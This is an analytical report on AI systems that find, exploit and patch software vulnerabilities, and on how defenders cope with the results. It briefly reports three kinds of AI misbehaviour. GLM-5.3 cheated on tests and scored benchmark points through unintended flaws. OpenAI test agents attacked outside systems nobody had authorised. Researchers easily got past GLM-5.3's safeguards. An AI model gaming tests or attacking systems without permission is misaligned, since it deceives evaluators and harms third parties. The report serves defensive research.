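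In 2004, Rescorla used public records of vulnerabilities in widely used software to test whether fixing flaws depletes the supply. If it does, people should find fewer flaws as a given version ages. Rescorla found no statistically significant decline in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Analysing all 1,391 flaws together, in a way that exaggerated depletion, gave a half-life of about 2.5 years, the time in which people would find half of the flaws. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

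Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, replied in 2006 with better data on a single system, OpenBSD, whose developers give security a high priority. They traced each flaw through the source code's history to find when it first appeared. Over seven and a half years, reports of flaws that were present at the start fell from 58 in the first half to 28 in the second. They estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws by the end. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

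The two sides' findings are closer than their conclusions suggest. Ozment and Schechter found that it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original flaws, which is similar to Rescorla's most favourable estimate. The evidence for depletion is better because the dates are more accurate, but it comes from the code of unusually careful developers. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline in discoveries may reflect a loss of interest in old code. Lbath and colleagues still describe depletion as an open question.

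AI could use up the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities much faster than human researchers did. It could also enlarge the effective supply by finding flaws that people would never have noticed, including the old ones now being found in well-studied code. Ozment and Schechter could not control for effort, but researchers now can, by running the same model with the same budget on the same program after each round of fixes. A steep fall in new finds would suggest that the supply is being depleted. But if the next model found just as many, defenders would have to repeat the work with every new generation, and would be at risk whenever attackers got a new model first.

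### Whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws

If a maintainer fixes a flaw that no attacker would ever have found, the fix prevents no attacks and may cause some. Rescorla built a cost model around this possibility. When a researcher reports a flaw, attackers learn of it from the published fix and attack machines that lack the fix, at a cost Cpub. If the researcher stays silent, there is no cost unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw. In that case the attacker exploits it secretly, at a cost Cpriv, until someone notices and publishes it, and then the public attacks follow as well. With p as the chance of rediscovery, reporting the flaw reduces total harm only if:

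p × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub

Suppose that public attacks would cost $10 million and secret ones a further $5 million. Reporting is then worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery is above 10/15, or 67 per cent. If automatic updates cut the cost of public attacks to $1 million, the threshold falls to 1/6, or 17 per cent. Rescorla recognised that faster patching would strengthen the case for disclosure and that faster attacks based on patches would weaken it, and AI may speed up both.

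Rescorla assumed that researchers find flaws more or less at random from a large pool, so he expected the chance of rediscovery to be very low. A member of a mailing list objected that people tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla agreed that the extent of rediscovery was an open question. Schneier argued that flaws vary in how hard they are to find, so different people are likely to find the same easy ones. The Heartbleed flaw, for example, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers found it independently within two days of each other.

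Two studies have measured how often people independently find the same vulnerability. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* examined the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited outside researchers between 2002 and 2004. At least two people had independently reported 14 of them, or 7.7 per cent, before the patch came out, usually within a few months. The true share may be higher, since Microsoft may not have credited every later finder.

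The estimate of 5.7 per cent a year comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It used a private group's records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Other people found and published 0.87 per cent of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical 90-day period, and 40 per cent over the full 14 years. At the annual rate, an attacker with 100 secret flaws would lose only about six a year to other people's discoveries. Ablon and Bogart note that so few flaws might be found by more than one party either because flaws are plentiful or because they are very hard to find.

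The annual figure of 5.7 per cent may be too low. It is the median of yearly values that varied widely, and the same report gives the exploits an average life of 6.9 years. The calculation of that average assumes a constant risk, which implies a loss of about 13.5 per cent a year. But it excludes 80 of the 207 exploits, including those for products that nobody updates any more, so 13.5 per cent may be too high. A range of 6 to 14 per cent seems safer than the single figure.

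Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that even this range comes from one small and perhaps unusual collection. The range also covers only flaws that became public, and does not measure how many of the flaws a rival attacker held in secret. Ozment's rate is much higher, probably because it compares public researchers with one another. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build secret stocks look for different flaws, and use different methods, from people who publish.

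AI could narrow that difference. Ozment lists similar tools as one reason that people find the same flaws, and attackers and defenders may soon be running the same few models. Each fix would then be more valuable, because it would be more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker already had. Each delay would also be more dangerous, which is why Project Zero and Anthropic shortened their disclosure deadlines. The most direct test would be to check, when investigators catch someone using a zero-day, whether a defender's model had already reported it to the maintainer. If this rarely happened, defenders' discoveries would be removing few of the flaws that attackers use.

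### Giving defenders a head start

If the same models help both sides, a developer can try to favor defenders by giving them access first. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it limited its Mythos Preview model to selected partners. The hope is that defenders will use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have one as good.

The race model gives a rough idea of what this is worth. If attackers can do nothing for the first h days, they can win only against operators who still lack the fix by then:

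chance that the exploit comes first = e^(−bh) × a ÷ (a + b)

If an exploit takes 3 days on average and a fix takes 30, a 90-day head start for defenders cuts the attackers' chance of having an exploit before the fix is installed from 91 to 5 per cent. The head start helps slower operators much less. A company that takes six months to patch 90 per cent of its machines, as in the figures that Lbath and colleagues cite, has an average installation time of about 78 days in this model, so attackers would still have a 30 per cent chance.

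These figures assume that attackers learn nothing during the head start, which is realistic only while the flaw and its fix are secret. Once the patch is public, attackers can study it with the tools they already have. If attackers take an average of 30 days to produce an exploit that way, and operators take the same time to install the fix, attackers have about a 50 per cent chance of winning. Early access would then keep that chance from rising to 91 per cent, but it would not give defenders the near-certain win that the formula implies. Early access therefore helps most while defenders are finding flaws and preparing patches in private, and less while operators are installing the patches.

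Restricting a model also makes maintainers and security teams who are not among the selected partners wait along with the attackers, though the software they look after may be no less important. It achieves little if attackers have good alternatives. According to Lbath and colleagues, AI agents could already find, confirm and patch real flaws without human help by October 2025. Within months, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched those agents at finding and confirming flaws.

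The speed of repair may limit the benefit even more than the length of the head start does. *Bugonomics*, a recent work cited by Lbath and colleagues, argues that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to fixing them. Suppose that a project can fix 10 flaws a week and that AI raises the number of valid reports from 10 to 30 a week. After a year, the project would have a backlog of more than 1,000 known flaws. It would then gain more from help with writing, testing and releasing patches than from another tool for finding flaws, which would only add to the backlog.

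A good ranking becomes more valuable in this situation. The narrow rule from the example in the first section, with 80 per cent coverage for 10 per cent effort, would pick 3 of the 30 weekly reports, which the project could easily fix first. But existing predictors like EPSS depend on public information, which does not yet exist for a privately reported flaw. So maintainers would have to rank new reports mostly by severity and by how easily an attacker could find and reach the flaw.

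One could judge a head start afterwards by measuring what share of operators had installed fixes for the serious flaws the restricted model found by the time an open-weight model could find them too. A high share would support early access. If most of the flaws still had no patch, the extra months would have been better spent on repair. The *Bugonomics* argument would be wrong if the time from report to fix stayed short as the number of reports grew.

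## Experiments on finding, exploiting and fixing flaws

Giving defenders early access to a model helps only while the model can do things that freely available ones cannot. In experiments since 2024, AI agents have found and confirmed flaws in real software without human help, and more than nine in ten of the flaws that the best systems report are genuine. Agents also write working exploits and patches, though researchers know much less about how often the patches are correct. By most estimates, open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best closed models.

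### Prepared flaws and live code

In a benchmark, researchers give a model software with known flaws and count how many it finds, exploits or fixes. Because they know the answers, they can score thousands of attempts automatically, compare models on identical tasks and see what each model missed. In live code, nobody knows how many flaws there are, so researchers can only run the model and ask the maintainer or an outside expert whether each flaw it reports is real.

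A benchmark score does not translate directly into results on live code. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It could find a smaller share of the flaws in a web browser, because the benchmark contains only flaws that someone had already found, and the hardest ones to find may not be among them.

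Models can also score points in ways that the designers did not intend. In one exploit benchmark, only 36.4 to 83.1 per cent of successes, depending on the model, used the intended flaw, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. An attacker would not care which flaw worked, but the other successes make the score a poor measure of how well a model can exploit a particular flaw. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 reached some correct answers by cheating in tests by the security company Irregular.

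Models can also become too capable for existing benchmarks to measure. Anthropic said that when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model's abilities. According to Epoch AI, a research group, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on several early tests, which hid a large difference in their ability to write exploits that harder benchmarks later revealed.

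The best-known contest with prepared flaws was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The teams' systems had to find and patch flaws that the organisers had inserted into open-source projects. DARPA announced the results in August 2025. By June 2026 the security firm RunSybil had described how to reproduce top results from the contest with publicly available models and $600.

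### Autonomy, precision and evidence

Lbath and colleagues, three of whom work at NIST, collected more than 50,000 papers, company reports and other sources to map what AI systems had done by November 2026. They rate how much of the work the systems did without a human on each of four tasks: finding a flaw, confirming it (usually with a working proof), writing a patch and checking a patch.

| Level | What the system does | First shown for finding flaws |
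|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | – |
| A1 | Advises a human, who does the work | – |
| A2 | Carries out steps that a human specifies | January 2024 |
| A3 | Plans and runs the task, but a human sets up each target or helps when the system gets stuck | October 2024 |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without help | June 2025 |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works across many of them for long periods | July 2026 |

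A human who checks the results afterwards does not lower the level. Patching reached A4 in October 2025, four months after discovery did. The A5 entry comes from an unplanned incident in which agents being tested at OpenAI attacked outside systems that nobody had told them to attack.

Lbath and colleagues measure correctness by precision, here meaning the share of reported flaws that are real, not the share that attackers exploit. A system reaches a level only if most of its results are correct. They call a system expert if about nine in ten results are correct, or if its precision matches the published rate for human experts where one exists. A higher category covers expert precision on code that people and fuzzers (programs that test software with huge numbers of generated inputs) had already examined for years.

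They also grade the evidence. E1 is the developer's own report, E2 is a report with details that others can check, such as named targets, and E3 is confirmation by an independent party. The main map uses only results on real software, and benchmarks serve as supporting evidence.

AI agents did most of the reading and scoring for the map, and two of the authors reviewed every entry. When these two first scored 16 parts of the map themselves, they agreed with the agents on 10. They then spelled out their scoring rules, the agents rescored the map, and agreement rose to 15 of 16. The second figure probably overstates how reliable the map is, because by then the authors were reviewing the agents' answers instead of scoring from scratch. Some dates also depend on a single source. Without one company's report, the map would show discovery reaching A4 in August 2025 instead of June.

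### How many of the reported flaws are real

That report came from XBOW, whose agent searches for flaws and submits them through HackerOne, a platform where companies invite such submissions. The table compares that report with three later results from Lbath and colleagues' review.

| System | Date | Share genuine | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW | June 2025 | 72% of 886 closed reports | E1: XBOW's account of the companies' verdicts |
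| Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings | E3: independent firms |
| Aikido Attack, a commercial agent | May 2026 | 96% | E3: a security firm |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in a published harness | October 2026 | 94.5% | E2: a paper with checkable details |

XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before sending them, which probably raised the share that were genuine. The company had submitted 1,060 reports in all, so 174 were still open. The final share could range from 60 per cent, if none of those proved genuine, to 77 per cent, if all did.

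The result for Mythos Preview is the most impressive because experts had already reviewed much of the code for years. But it applies only to the findings that the outside firms assessed, and if those were the most promising ones, the rate for the rest would be lower. Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity.

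DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, and a harness is the software that gives a model tools, instructions and relevant code. Anyone can obtain both, so finding flaws with expert precision no longer requires access to a restricted model. But the test covered a single production codebase, and precision might be lower on other software.

These percentages can't be used to rank the four systems, because the systems searched different code and had different judges. They also cover only systems that someone chose to write about, which may not be typical. In the maintainers' accounts that Lbath and colleagues collected, the share of reports confirmed ranged from about 5 per cent for the data-transfer tool curl in 2025 to 97 per cent for wolfSSL, an encryption library.

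Precision also does not measure how many flaws a system missed. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws. One tool makes 10 reports, 9 of them real, so it has a precision of 90 per cent but misses 91 flaws. A second tool makes 130 reports, 60 of them real, so it has a precision of only 46 per cent but misses 40 flaws. The first tool would count as an expert on Lbath and colleagues' scale, while the second would not count at all.

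A maintainer with little time would prefer the cautious tool, because each false report can waste hours. An attacker who can test leads automatically might prefer the eager one, since a false lead wastes only computing time. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the balance between attackers and defenders depends on the share of all flaws that each side finds, and precision does not measure that share. Researchers could estimate it from the overlap between independent searches, or by hiding flaws in real projects, as DARPA did.

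### Writing exploits

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, tested two models on 100 known vulnerabilities in web applications. They first reproduced every flaw on isolated copies of the software, which took more than 600 hours of work. They gave the models increasing amounts of information and checked whether the models' code triggered each flaw.

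| Information and help given | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| Also the full files that the patch changed | 21% | 34% |
| Also other relevant parts of the code | 38% | 54% |
| Also better prompts, worked examples and feedback | 68% | 72% |

Most failures occurred because the models lacked information about the application, such as how its files were organised. The 8 per cent success rate therefore reflects this lack of information more than the models' ability to write exploits. Current agents can look up much of this information themselves, so the figure is far too low as an estimate of what attackers could do now with a description of an open-source web flaw.

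The sample probably favours easier cases, because Zhao and colleagues started with 175 candidates and kept only the 100 that were open source and that they could reproduce. But exploit code written by people is not very reliable either. In *AEAS*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) examined more than 600 public exploit candidates for 47 vulnerabilities and found that only 51.4 per cent achieved their intended effect.

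Newer models succeeded at harder tasks. The security researcher Sean Heelan asked systems built on GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a JavaScript interpreter, under several combinations of protections. GPT-5.2 completed every task and Opus 4.5 completed all but two, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits*. All the tasks involved the same program, so the result may not extend to better-defended software such as a browser.

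*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview on a benchmark of flaws in browser engines, the part of a browser that runs web pages. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 12 per cent of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 per cent. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the counts as 50 and 56.

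A difference of six successes could easily be due to chance. If the attempts were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from a lead of about 3 percentage points for GLM-5.3 to a lead of about 6 points for Mythos Preview. The interval is probably wider, because repeated attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together.

A success rate of 12 per cent per attempt is also more useful to an attacker than it sounds, because the attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 12 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one exploit 72 per cent of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁰). The true figure would be lower because every attempt would fail on some flaws, but an attacker could then move on to another flaw.

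Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and argues for restricting such models. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. According to KrASIA, Z.ai describes its model more modestly, as better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation.

### Turning patches into exploits

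In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, without human help, wrote 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. It also used 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, to build 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Keeping source code private therefore no longer gives much protection once a patch is out.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), an Epoch AI study, tested whether an attacker could do this with an open-weight model. Mozilla's fixes appear in Firefox's public code before users receive them in an update. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. In each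 case it built a web page that could steal a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

If fixes became public at a steady rate over a weekly release cycle, about five in seven would be visible for more than two days before the update. An attacker as fast as GLM-5.3 would usually have an exploit before users could install the fix. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and moving them faster from test versions to the main release.

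All the attacks on the most recent versions used the same additional flaw, which was not yet public, so the six successes are not independent pieces of evidence. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing, though Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

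The $1,000 price also doesn't include the cost of preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. A criminal group could recover that cost over many attacks, but it might deter someone who wanted to try only once.

### Writing patches

Patches are harder to judge than exploits. An exploit either works or does not, but a patch has to remove the cause of the flaw without breaking anything else, and no set of tests can establish that for every possible input.

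Suppose an image viewer corrupts its memory when a picture is too large, and the finder proves it with a picture 70,000 pixels wide. A patch that rejects pictures wider than 65,000 pixels would stop this one and pass the project's usual tests, but the flaw would remain if a picture that is too tall causes the same fault. A patch that rejects any picture more than 5,000 pixels wide or tall would remove the flaw but make the viewer useless for large panoramas, and it would still pass the tests if all the test pictures were smaller. Human programmers also make such mistakes.

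Lbath and colleagues found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80 per cent of the vulnerabilities in a benchmark of real CVEs, while the closed models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81 to 84 per cent. Using a closed model therefore made little difference on these tasks. But the flaws were already public, and the models may have seen some of the official fixes in training, so the rate for newly found flaws could be lower.

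In a report cited by Lbath and colleagues, the software company 1Password concludes that AI-written patches for "complex, novel vulnerabilities" are often "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects" (FLAWED). The title of the first version, from August 2026, referred to frontier models' patches in general, and the November revision narrowed it to complex and novel flaws. The narrower conclusion is compatible with an 80 per cent success rate on known CVEs.

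AI-written patches have also gone into real software. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. In OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service for selected partners, only 0.53 per cent of fixes had to be rolled back. This does not show that AI-written patches are more complete than human ones, because people roll back a fix when it causes visible trouble, and a patch that leaves part of a flaw open usually causes none.

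A second model could catch some bad patches. On one benchmark, a language model acting as judge agreed with a careful human reader on about 85 per cent of fixes. Suppose 80 per cent of patches are good and the judge is right 85 per cent of the time about both good and bad ones. Of every 100 patches, it would accept 68 good ones and 3 bad ones, so 96 per cent of accepted patches would be good. It would also reject 12 good patches. If the judge and the patch writer tended to make the same mistakes, more bad patches would get through.

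Lbath and colleagues call remediation the least measured part of their map. Independent parties have verified the best results for finding and confirming flaws, but most of the evidence on checking patches comes from the developers themselves. In the most useful experiment, maintainers would review a random sample of AI-written and human-written patches without knowing which were which, then look for remaining flaws several months later.

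### How long closed models stay ahead

Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Their answers differ partly because they measure different things.

| Measure | Delay of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| First documented unaided use on real software, most findings genuine | about 10 months |
| First documented unaided use on real software, expert precision | about 14 months |
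| Twelve security benchmarks | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests (GLM-5.2) | 4–7 months |
| CAISI's assessment (GLM-5.3) | about 4 months |

Lbath and colleagues calculated how long open-weight models lagged in finding and confirming flaws in real software. They consider these delays upper bounds, since someone may have used an open-weight model successfully months before anyone published a result. For the benchmark estimate, they fitted parallel lines to 104 record-setting scores, allowing for differences in difficulty between benchmarks and a single delay for open-weight models. This gave a delay of 7.6 months (95 per cent interval 5.4 to 10.0). The method assumes that the gap has stayed constant since 2024, so it would miss a recent narrowing.

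There is some evidence that the gap between open-weight and closed models is narrowing. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

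AISI warned that these results did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 matched it on the browser-engine benchmark in August. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the same model 6 to 7 months behind across a wider set of tests, so the match on exploits may not extend to every skill.

Open-weight models can also catch up without a new base model. KrASIA reports that Z.ai changed only the post-training between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, yet the score on the exploit benchmark ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek did not get as far.

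### What a few months are worth

Restricting a model therefore delays attackers' access to its abilities but does not prevent it. The value of the delay depends heavily on whether it lasts four months or eight. Suppose that the company from the previous section, which needs six months to patch 90 per cent of its machines, has fixes ready on the first day, and that exploits take three days on average to develop. If defenders had a four-month head start, attackers would have a 21 per cent chance of having an exploit before a given machine was patched. An eight-month head start would reduce this to 4 per cent.

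The fixes will not be ready on the first day, however, because defenders have to find the flaws and maintainers have to write patches. If that takes three of the four months, only one month is left to install the patches, and the attackers' chance is about 66 per cent. Finishing repairs a month sooner helps defenders as much as another month of restricted access, and repair time is the part they can control.

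Safeguards are a separate reason to prefer closed models. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their tests. The same methods did not work on Anthropic's protected models. Epoch AI's researchers met no refusals when they presented their work as a security exercise. The developer of a closed model can also monitor use and ban customers, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release.

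Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work, but argues that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools too. This argument supports access for maintainers more clearly than access for everyone, because an AI developer can let maintainers use a closed model without publishing its weights.

### From experiments to attackers' behaviour

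These experiments show what a model can do for a skilled team with a budget and a working test environment, but not how many attackers have such a team or choose to use AI. AISI's simulated networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Real software often has several layers of protection. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that some of the flaws Mythos Preview found would do harm only when combined with others, and Willison notes that Firefox's existing defences blocked many of the attempted attacks.

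The tests may also underestimate determined attackers, who can combine several models with human expertise and keep trying for months. AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated their capabilities.

According to Blanco, the researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that by 6 October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is some evidence against an immediate wave of spectacular attacks, but not against less visible misuse. Someone who runs the model privately leaves no record with a provider, and investigators who find an exploit may be unable to tell what wrote it. Zero-day attacks can also go undetected for much longer than a month.

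## Whether defenders use the tools and fix what is found

Finding flaws in bulk makes users safer only if someone checks each report, fixes the code, releases the new version and installs it. In 2026 the reports maintainers received became much more accurate, but most of the flaws reported in bulk remained unfixed. According to the latest figures on patch installation, operators had not fully patched even flaws already under attack.

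### What maintainers receive

The small team that maintains curl, a free data-transfer tool with an estimated 30 billion installations, has documented its experience with vulnerability reports unusually well. In 2025 the team confirmed only about 5 per cent of the reports it received. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, ended cash rewards for valid reports at the start of February 2026. By March, reports of invented flaws had almost stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that almost every report now involves AI and that most are very good. Contacts at more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they saw the same change. Better models probably account for much of the improvement, though at curl the end of the rewards may also have driven away people who submitted guesses in the hope of being paid.

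A good report can still describe something that isn't a vulnerability. The table shows four batches of reports that curl received in 2026. The figures come from *Daniel's week, April 11, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg's email of June 12, 2026, and the posts *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) and *curl on OSS-Scanner*. OSS Scanner is an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects at their request.

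| Batch | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One week of ordinary reports, April | 7 | 1 |
| Scan with Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 |
| A week's search by an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, June | 22 | 1 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

Eight of the 79 reports, or about 10 per cent, described vulnerabilities, but most of the rest were not false alarms. Of the 45 OSS Scanner reports, five (11 per cent) described vulnerabilities, 36 described ordinary bugs, three described no bug, and one proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 91 per cent pointed to a real problem. Curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which lowered the share of reports counted as vulnerabilities.

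Much of the difference between published rates of valid findings comes from the standard used to judge them. Anthropic (2026) reports on its disclosure dashboard that outside security firms judged 94.2 per cent of 6,376 findings valid. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the valid findings include duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. A project could therefore decide that most of such a batch are not vulnerabilities without contradicting the firms. The sources of the reports also differ. The 97 per cent that Lbath and colleagues give for wolfSSL, the encryption library, comes from the company's own post about an Anthropic initiative, while curl's 5 per cent covered reports from anyone who chose to send one.

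Stenberg finds that AI tools are bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity, and says human reporters are too. The errors in the scanner's batch tended to overstate urgency, as models' errors did when researchers asked them to choose SSVC actions. But a maintainer can't safely skim these reports. In September an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported one of the worst curl flaws in a long time, which under rare conditions could let a malicious server run commands on a user's machine.

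### Why better reports mean more work

By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. For each one, someone has to verify the claim and judge its importance. If the problem is real, the team also has to write a patch, and for a vulnerability it must work out which versions are affected and publish an advisory. A false report costs only the sorting:

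weekly work = reports × (sorting time + share needing repair × repair time)

Suppose, for illustration, that sorting a report takes three hours and a repair takes eight. If a team receives 3.5 reports a week and 5 per cent need a repair, it has about 12 hours of work. In 2026 about 43 per cent of curl's reports described plain bugs and somewhat more than 11 per cent described vulnerabilities, so about 55 per cent needed a repair. At that rate, seven reports a week would take about 52 hours, more than four times the work for twice the reports. This roughly matches Stenberg's account of days spent almost entirely on security reports and of concern for the whole team's health.

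Maintainers have tried several ways to reduce the load. Stenberg's slides on the earlier wave of bad reports list instant bans and a requirement to disclose AI use. Curl now asks reporters for a short opening paragraph written by a human, a reproducer (a script that triggers the flaw) and, if possible, a patch. Lbath and colleagues found two bounty programmes that require proof with each report, but they found no measurement of the requirement's effect.

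Requiring a reproducer should stop reports of invented flaws, but it is a weaker filter than it used to be. Writing one once took skill and is now, in Stenberg's words, "just a prompt or two". Four-fifths of the OSS Scanner reports were ordinary bugs, even though they came with reproducers. A reproducer shows that a bug exists, but the maintainer still has to decide whether it could hurt anyone.

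Curl also took more drastic steps, which Stenberg describes in *Scrutinize our assessments* and neighbouring posts. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. Since 26 October it has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read these discussions before a fix ships, but Stenberg accepts that risk because the project keeps severe flaws private and could quickly recognise over 90 per cent of recent submissions as less than severe.

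The curl project can't simply dismiss minor flaws. Each CVE record creates work for security teams around the world, which is a reason to issue fewer, but a reporter can appeal if the project refuses to issue one. In one such case MITRE, which decided the appeal, asked curl for its reasons three times between February and June 2026 before agreeing that the bug didn't need a CVE number.

Some projects have started searching their own code for vulnerabilities before outsiders do. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* gives the growing volume of AI-generated reports as one reason for the foundation's scanning programme, which a donation from Anthropic made possible.

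### Which reports lead to fixes

Lbath and colleagues compared how many reports led to a fix across nine sets, which they grouped by how the finder reaches the code's owner. Three of the programmes behind the reports predate AI discovery: Project Zero, OSS-Fuzz (a Google service that continuously tests open-source software with generated inputs) and syzbot, which does similar work on the Linux kernel. Big Sleep is Google's AI agent for finding flaws, and Patch the Planet is a programme run by Trail of Bits.

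| Programme | Route | Reported | Fixed | Share | Period or date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Built into the owner's work | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% | Within 90 days, 2021 study |
| Project Zero | Selected reports | 376 | 351 | 93% | Reports from 2019–2021 |
| Big Sleep | Selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% | October 2026 |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected reports | 62 | 36 | 58% | February 2026 |
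| syzbot | Bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% | Within 90 days, 2019–2023 |
| Patch the Planet | Bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% | November 2026 |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | Bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% | November 2026 |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% | November 2026 |
| XBOW | Bulk, through HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% | June 2025 |

Selected reports did far better, and syzbot's 26 per cent shows that bulk reports had this problem before language models. But the programmes searched different software and found flaws of different severity, and Lbath and colleagues warn that the reporting route alone can't explain the gap. For instance, Anthropic's direct reports did not go through the independent check and may include false positives, so even equally willing maintainers would probably fix fewer of them.

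Maintainers have also had less time to fix recently reported flaws, but that can't be the whole reason so few flaws have known patches, unless maintainers fixed many without Anthropic noticing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted the dashboard's figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, the dashboard listed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 known patches. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those flaws would still have lacked a known patch more than five months later.

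Flaws can also go unfixed when the reports are genuine. When XBOW published its figures, the companies that received its reports had judged about 640 of them genuine but had fixed only 130 flaws. Trail of Bits gives a slightly earlier count for Patch the Planet, which covers 2,036 potential bugs. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466, fixes for another 213 were awaiting a decision, and the other 1,357 had no fix yet. A third of the potential bugs thus had a fix written, and maintainers had merged 69 per cent of those fixes. Writing the fixes therefore looks like a bigger obstacle than getting maintainers to accept them, although the count includes reports closed during triage, which may need no fix.

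Anthropic told the press in May that maintainers had become a major bottleneck, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. Anthropic's own figures show another bottleneck before findings reach maintainers. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and the six firms that Anthropic pays to check them had reviewed 6,376. The firms confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 firm-reviewed findings on to maintainers. Some of the other 4,100 or so confirmed findings are duplicates, but many are real flaws that nobody has yet had the capacity to report. (Anthropic's dashboard divides the 5,087 reports between the two routes slightly differently from the table.)

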